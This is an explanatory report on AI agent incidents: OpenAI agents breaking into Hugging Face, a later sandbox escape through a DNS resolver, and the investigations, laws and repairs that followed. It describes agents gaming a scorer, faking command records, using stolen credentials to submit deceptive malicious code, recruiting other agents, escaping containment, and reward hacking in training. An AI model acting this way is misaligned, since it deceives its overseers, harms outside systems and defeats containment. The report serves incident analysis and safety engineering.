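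OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files and, pieced together, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read in the time they had, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

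The later visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI had found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, found by searching for any use of the main board. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of the agents' project, but it was an agent's name.

### What the agents were after

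About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. IM1, OpenAI's internal research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others worked as recruiters, persuading agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

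Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most of their activity was aimed at getting around that check. They turned to Hugging Face to look for other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

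In July, OpenAI said that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. Its August report is much closer to the outside account, in which the agents were looking for clues about the scorer. This agreement is limited evidence, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation and both accounts rely on OpenAI's records. The two aims also overlap, since a record of a successful run could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. The stronger evidence for the outside account is that many agents were already confident their tasks had no legitimate solution.

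*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action does not establish a model's motive. The motive affects which repair will work. A simple filter may be enough if the model acted for a benign reason, but a model that is deliberately subverting its developer will find a way around the filter.

Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' aim from the agents' messages and reasoning, but such inferences can be wrong, as Anthropic found. In July, the company said that Claude models had attacked real systems during tests because they apparently believed the systems were simulated. It later reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, after editing the evidence about whether the systems were real. When the edits made it clearer that they were, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.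 Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

A similar test of IM1 would involve telling agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then seeing whether they still try to break into other companies' systems. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and said that even its own researchers had no access. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but its agents had played a much smaller part.

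### How the limits affect causal conclusions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work, the May message boards, and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

The one causal question OpenAI added was whether ExploitGym had contributed. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it had, because impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. Their answer is credible, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour the test explains. Because training was out of scope, the investigators could compare the test only with other conditions of the same runs. The terms of an investigation can shape the causes it finds, as manuals did in Hollnagel's study.

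Their report also includes an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI counted only 22% of tasks as unsolved. If the two figures are comparable, models must have passed some tasks that can't be solved as intended by using an unintended route, so OpenAI's list of unsolved tasks leaves out some of them.

The choice of transcripts limits what anyone can learn about why agents joined. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators' main set included only transcripts from those that had used the board. A high share of impossible tasks among these agents could mean that such tasks led them to the board, or only that such tasks were common. Telling the difference requires transcripts from agents that had not used the board. OpenAI's comparison of solved and unsolved tasks partly fills this gap.

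Missing records have little effect on the totals. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of activity on the board, although most transcripts lacked a small part of the run. Even if a tenth of the activity is missing from the records, hundreds of agents still took part in the attack.

Claims about the order of events are less reliable, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions and the investigators had to reconstruct them. A gap in the record could hide which agent first proposed an idea or which message changed another agent's decision. Gaps also make it hard to establish that something never happened. For example, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access, and the company found a fourth incident when it later examined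 that set.

Agents had also altered the evidence, faking the record of a command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but subtler changes would be harder to detect, so the true share may be higher. In their reasoning, the agents described this as a way to fool the scorer, not people, but the false entries could still lead an investigator to name a command that never ran as a cause of the breach. It is safer to rely on steps confirmed by a separate record, such as Hugging Face's own logs. The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, so the evidence about their reasoning was probably less affected. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

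Using GPT-5.6 Sol introduced another kind of error. It was one of the models under investigation, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from a footnote. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The first AI analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

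Random mistakes would make the findings less precise, but a consistent bias in the agents' favour would distort them, affecting conclusions about motive and deception more than counts of agents or messages. Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have caught it. They also say that humans could not have investigated so much material in the time they had.

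OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They note that it removed information about how it trained and used IM1, which an outsider would need to test a claim about training. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI also limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. Readers therefore have less material for checking the investigators' interpretation.

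### METR's list and the argument over independence

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what a full investigation should establish. The Decoder summarises the questions, and the August report covers about half of them:

| METR's question | August investigation |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Answered |
| Which safeguards were active? | Partly answered; their effectiveness was out of scope |
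| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Answered from transcripts, without reruns of IM1 |
| Did agents deceive people or work together? | Answered, with some uncertainty about deception |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | Out of scope |
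| Would the planned repairs address the root causes? | Out of scope |

To answer all of these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It would also like ablation tests on the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also supports narrower investigations that establish basic facts sooner.

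Wijk and colleagues defend their work at OpenAI as "an excellent precedent". The company gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, and invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. A second account was public less than seven weeks after the breach, whereas the NTSB took about 20 months to complete its report on the Tempe crash.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion object that OpenAI limited the questions, held the evidence, could cut text from the report and will decide whether to invite outside investigators next time. One critic praises the investigators but denies that their report was independent. He or she wants a neutral body with "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and would consider a law requiring companies to submit to investigation after incidents above a set severity. The NTSB can compel a company to hand over evidence, and the company can't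 edit the findings.

In a footnote that partly supports the critics, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little reason to think the company dictated them. OpenAI's control over the scope did more damage, because it left the most important causal questions to the company.

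Voluntary access can go further. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR will get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Even with good access to training data, investigators may not find a clear answer. Anthropic searched its own data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Similar reasoning appeared in training but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests training did not directly reward it. By contrast, OpenAI reported that probing by its agents increased during the part of training it examined.

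### Legal duties and proposals

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if the deadline is later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

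These duties may have little practical effect for some time. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 probably would not have covered IM1 anyway, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models calls for a root-cause analysis when a company reports a serious incident. But when the third draft appeared in 2025, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. Two companies could therefore follow the Code and still produce reports that are not comparable.

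California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law requires developers to describe the incident briefly but not to analyze its causes. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition of a critical safety incident.

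It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach meets that definition. Nobody was hurt, and the clause on deceiving the developer requires a material rise in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified records, but their stated aim was to fool a scorer. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identifies a challenge for US lawmakers in cases like this one, where a serious incident occurs in testing or training but poses no imminent catastrophic risk.

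Companies have begun to fill the gap with voluntary disclosure. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In these incidents, agents under development invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hid mistakes. Anthropic is also setting up a regular process with criteria for what it reports and when. Such disclosures can include cases that no law covers, but the company decides what outsiders learn. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked another company.

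IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach, with answers due by 1 October. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

In November, members of both parties proposed a bill to create a permanent cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An earlier US board, the Cyber Safety Review Board set up in 2022, could not compel companies to provide evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Unless Congress gives the new board stronger powers, it will depend on companies' cooperation, much as Wijk and colleagues did.

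## After the Hugging Face breach: choosing where to intervene

On 5 and 6 July, less than a week before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team rebuilt the package service that the agents were using to get online. Agents had taken administrator control of the service and overloaded it. The team removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the paths that agents had exploited and limited the types of request they could send. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

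At first the repairs seemed to hold. OpenAI's technical report lists three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, all of which failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time with messages written in folder names instead of in files. They took longer to regain administrator access, failing on 9 July and succeeding on 13 July through a different flaw.

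The repairs closed particular routes but did not remove the agents' reasons for looking for one. The test still contained tasks that no model had solved, and IM1 still had whatever habits it had learned in training. The package service still had its own connection to the internet, and no monitor read the agents' chains of thought during the tests. The people leading the response did not know about the first message board, so they had little reason to ask why agents had built it.

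Later disclosures suggest the problem was wider than one faulty service. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled those of July. According to the Romanian news outlet Mediafax, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the intrusion 54 days later.

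### Repairs against a system that adapts

The invented fault tree used earlier for a firm's agent can show why a sound repair may achieve little. The agent attempted a destructive command with probability 0.1, and the command got through by route B (probability 0.2) or route C (0.05), for a risk of 0.024 per job. Closing B would cut the risk to 0.005 if C stayed as it was. But if agents that find B closed turn to C, the chance of getting through there may rise, say to 0.2, which would leave the risk at 0.02.

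| Repair | Risk if C stays at 0.05 | Risk if closing B raises C to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Close B | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Halve the attempts | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Close B and halve the attempts | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

Closing B cuts the risk by 79% in the first case but by only 17% in the second. Halving the attempts halves the risk in both cases, because it lowers the risk on every route, including any the analyst left out of the tree. Closing B is the better single repair only if C's probability stays below 0.12.

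Fault trees come from a field where fixing one part seldom makes another more likely to fail. Replacing a pump, for example, doesn't make a worn valve more likely to leak. But an agent that has lost one route still has its task and often plenty of time to find another. If it shares a message board with other agents, they can all use a route that one of them finds. Nobody has measured how much effort OpenAI's agents moved to new routes after 6 July, but they were online again within two days.

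### Two ways to rank repairs

Safety specialists often rank repairs by type, since they rarely have reliable probabilities. The best-known ranking in occupational safety is the hierarchy of controls, which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health teaches in five levels. For a noisy machine, from most to least effective, they are:

1. **Elimination:** stop using the machine.
2. **Substitution:** buy a quieter one.
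3. **Engineering controls:** enclose it.
4. **Administrative controls:** limit the time that workers spend near it.
5. **Personal protective equipment:** give them ear defenders.

US hospitals have a similar tool, the action hierarchy. It appears in *RCA2*, the National Patient Safety Foundation's 2015 guidance on root cause analysis. Stronger actions include changes to buildings and "forcing functions", which make the wrong action physically impossible, such as a connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube. Checklists, extra staff and software improvements are intermediate. Training, warnings and new policies are weaker. Under the guidance, each investigation team should recommend at least one stronger or intermediate action.

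Both rankings favour repairs that work even when people are tired, busy or forgetful. The reasoning is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence for it. In a 2017 Cochrane review of hearing loss at work, Christina Tikka and colleagues noted case studies in which engineering changes made workplaces much quieter, but they found no controlled studies of such changes. In the same year, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed eight years of root cause analyses at an American teaching hospital. Training was the most common type of solution, and several kinds of event recurred despite repeated analyses. We would expect this if weak actions such as training fail, but the study did not include a comparison hospital that chose stronger ones.

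OpenAI's July repairs would have scored well on both rankings, because blocking a path in software is an engineering control and works without anyone's attention. Agents got around the block because there were other paths. Neither ranking accounts for how many paths a repair covers or whether the hazard will change in response, and with agents these factors can matter more than the type of repair.

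### OpenAI's four areas

In August, OpenAI published a plan with four areas of work. Each area contains several kinds of repair, so sorting the areas by the two rankings takes some judgement.

| Area | Main changes | Hierarchy of controls | Action hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Remove or narrow internet access; isolate risky workloads | Elimination or engineering | Stronger |
| Monitoring | Have models check agents' reasoning and actions, and alert staff | Engineering if an alert stops the run; administrative if a person must | Intermediate or weaker |
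| Alignment | Reward agents for stopping when a task is broken; teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions | Closest to substitution | No clear place |
| Incident response | Set rules for escalating warnings and for who can stop a run | Administrative | Weaker |

Security comes first in both rankings. The August plan also goes further than the July repairs because it assumes that agents may take over any single service or machine. OpenAI wants several independent controls behind each one and prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the live internet, even indirectly.

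Alignment is the hardest intervention to place in the action hierarchy. The hierarchy puts training near the bottom, but that refers to training people, who forget what they learned or leave. Training a model changes the system itself, which is more like replacing the noisy machine. In the fault tree, alignment lowers the number of attempts, so it helps on every route. Its disadvantage is that nobody can yet examine a model and confirm that it will stay within its task, whereas an engineer can check whether a connection is closed.

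OpenAI also changed what staff must do when they are unsure. On 27 June, responders had let the test continue after an alert. According to OpenAI's shorter post, they should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is a considerable improvement, although it still depends on a person, and OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

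### The evidence for the plan

OpenAI's main evidence that such measures work is two estimates it made after the breach. The first is that a product's prompt and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. The second is that current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. The technical report attributes the first result to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to the Codex set-up in another, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI tested both.

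That result also supports only part of the plan, because OpenAI deliberately leaves some product safeguards out of tests like ExploitGym. It shows that attempts depend heavily on the instructions and software around a model, which is encouraging for companies trying to reduce them. It doesn't show whether the new network controls will hold or whether retrained models will behave better under a bare prompt.

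The monitoring estimate is more reassuring now that OpenAI has the 30-minute rule, because a day is plenty of time to stop a test if staff follow the rule. But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, so it may not hold for a different kind of incident.

### The incident of 20 September

An incident in September tested all four areas. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes it, drawing on OpenAI's report. An agent in training had to find information about the author of a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other search engines without success. It then guessed which benchmark the task came from and searched the benchmark's questions for the answer.

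When that failed too, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but OpenAI's controls blocked the request. The agent could still use a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and the resolver could reach the internet. The agent used it to send the chatbot a test question, asking for the capital of France, and received the answer "Paris". It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 included clues from the task and four asked for ways to reach the web.

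The sequence resembles July's, although the task had nothing to do with hacking. An agent was stuck, a control blocked the direct way out, and a supporting service provided another. OpenAI had removed the package service from its research sandboxes after the breach, and wrote in its August plan that supporting services must not become a way around the boundary. It had identified the right kind of weakness but missed one example of it when making repairs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, takes the escape as a sign that the August measures were insufficient, which is clearly right for containment.

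Monitoring did much better. According to Mediafax, it detected the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. In July, agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to shut ExploitGym down. But OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. It had sometimes treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had not got out, even though its requests had already left the sandbox.

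The response was the slowest part. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the limit OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts. A faster response is possible. In its account of tests by outside organisations, OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute detected unauthorised activity in its own tests of OpenAI's models in July, it contained the activity within about an hour.

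Agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours, so a delay of two and a half hours would have used up about a fifth of that time. The same delay might not matter when an agent is asking a chatbot about a blog post.

The result for alignment is less clear. OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly. A penalty makes an action less common after the model has tried it, so the penalty may still have been useful despite one escape. But the escape shows that a company can't rely on penalties to contain a model that is still in training. OpenAI decided not to resume training this model.

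OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tried again to break its own controls. A pause counts as elimination, the highest level in the hierarchy of controls, but it blocks every route only while it lasts.

The new repairs suit an adaptive system better than the July repairs did. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented this escape, and it now allows DNS requests only to a short list of approved domains. The July team had blocked paths it knew to be dangerous. An approved list also blocks destinations nobody has thought of, but only within the channel it covers. OpenAI's August plan had already called for approved lists for all outbound traffic, but the DNS resolver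 still provided a way out.

The full extent of the September failures is uncertain. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about this.

### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic had described its own fixes three weeks before the September incident, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cyber tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation and resumed them with new controls.

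One of these controls is a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. In the action hierarchy, this is closer to a forcing function than to a warning, because the run stops without anyone having to decide. But OpenAI had also expected its run to stop automatically in September, so the value of this control depends on whether it works in a real incident.

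Other measures aim to reduce attempts. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. It also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet instead of a statement that the model has no access. If access is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the false statement may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. OpenAI's plan relies more on teaching models to stop when a task is broken. The two approaches complement each other because some broken tasks will get past any check.

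Anthropic had already been fixing problems in its training. In February it noticed signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. It discarded three days of training, which removed the learned behaviour, and changed the tasks that had caused it.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or allowing cheating. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after they were repaired. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

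Anthropic then tested whether such flaws could cause serious misbehaviour. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on, then put it through simulated cyber tests with details taken from recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It misbehaved more than the version from before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

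OpenAI's account of its own training lacks a comparison like this one. The comparison is good evidence that rewarded cheating can produce this behaviour, and so that repairing training tasks is worth the effort. It doesn't show how much of the behaviour in real incidents came from rewarded cheating. All 80 tasks were flawed, whereas an ordinary training run mixes flawed tasks with many sound ones. Training another copy for as long on 80 sound tasks would show whether the extra training itself had any effect. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of the incidents.

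### Checking whether a repair worked

Repeating the original attack is the simplest check, but it can mislead. The three failed attempts on 6 July showed that some requests no longer worked, but the agents were online two days later.

A better check is to put the model back in the original situation and let it act freely. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes doing this with a small set of internal environments in which a model had misbehaved. With new safeguards in place, OpenAI caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments for no good reason. A stricter judge might have rated that case as more severe, which would make the safeguards look less effective.

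Counting attempts and successes separately for each route also helps. In the invented fault tree, 1,000 jobs lead to 100 attempts and 24 successes on average. Suppose the firm closes B and still sees 100 attempts. If 5 succeed, the repair has worked as planned. If 20 succeed, all through C, agents have moved to the other route. Better training would reduce the number of attempts. A firm that counted only successes would take longer to notice these changes, and it couldn't tell whether agents were behaving better or the system was blocking more of their attempts.

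None of these checks can reveal a route that no agent has yet found. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model spend a long time trying to escape, under close supervision, before a test begins. A short trial can miss a rare escape. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in each run, 500 practice runs will produce no escapes about 61% of the time (0.999^500), but a test with 10,000 runs will produce about ten.

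To keep the chance of any escape in 10,000 runs below 5%, the escape rate has to be under about 1 in 195,000 runs. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 584,000 practice runs without an escape, assuming that runs are independent and that the model behaves the same way in practice as in the real test. Few companies will do that much testing before each evaluation, so they also need to limit how much an agent can do after it escapes.
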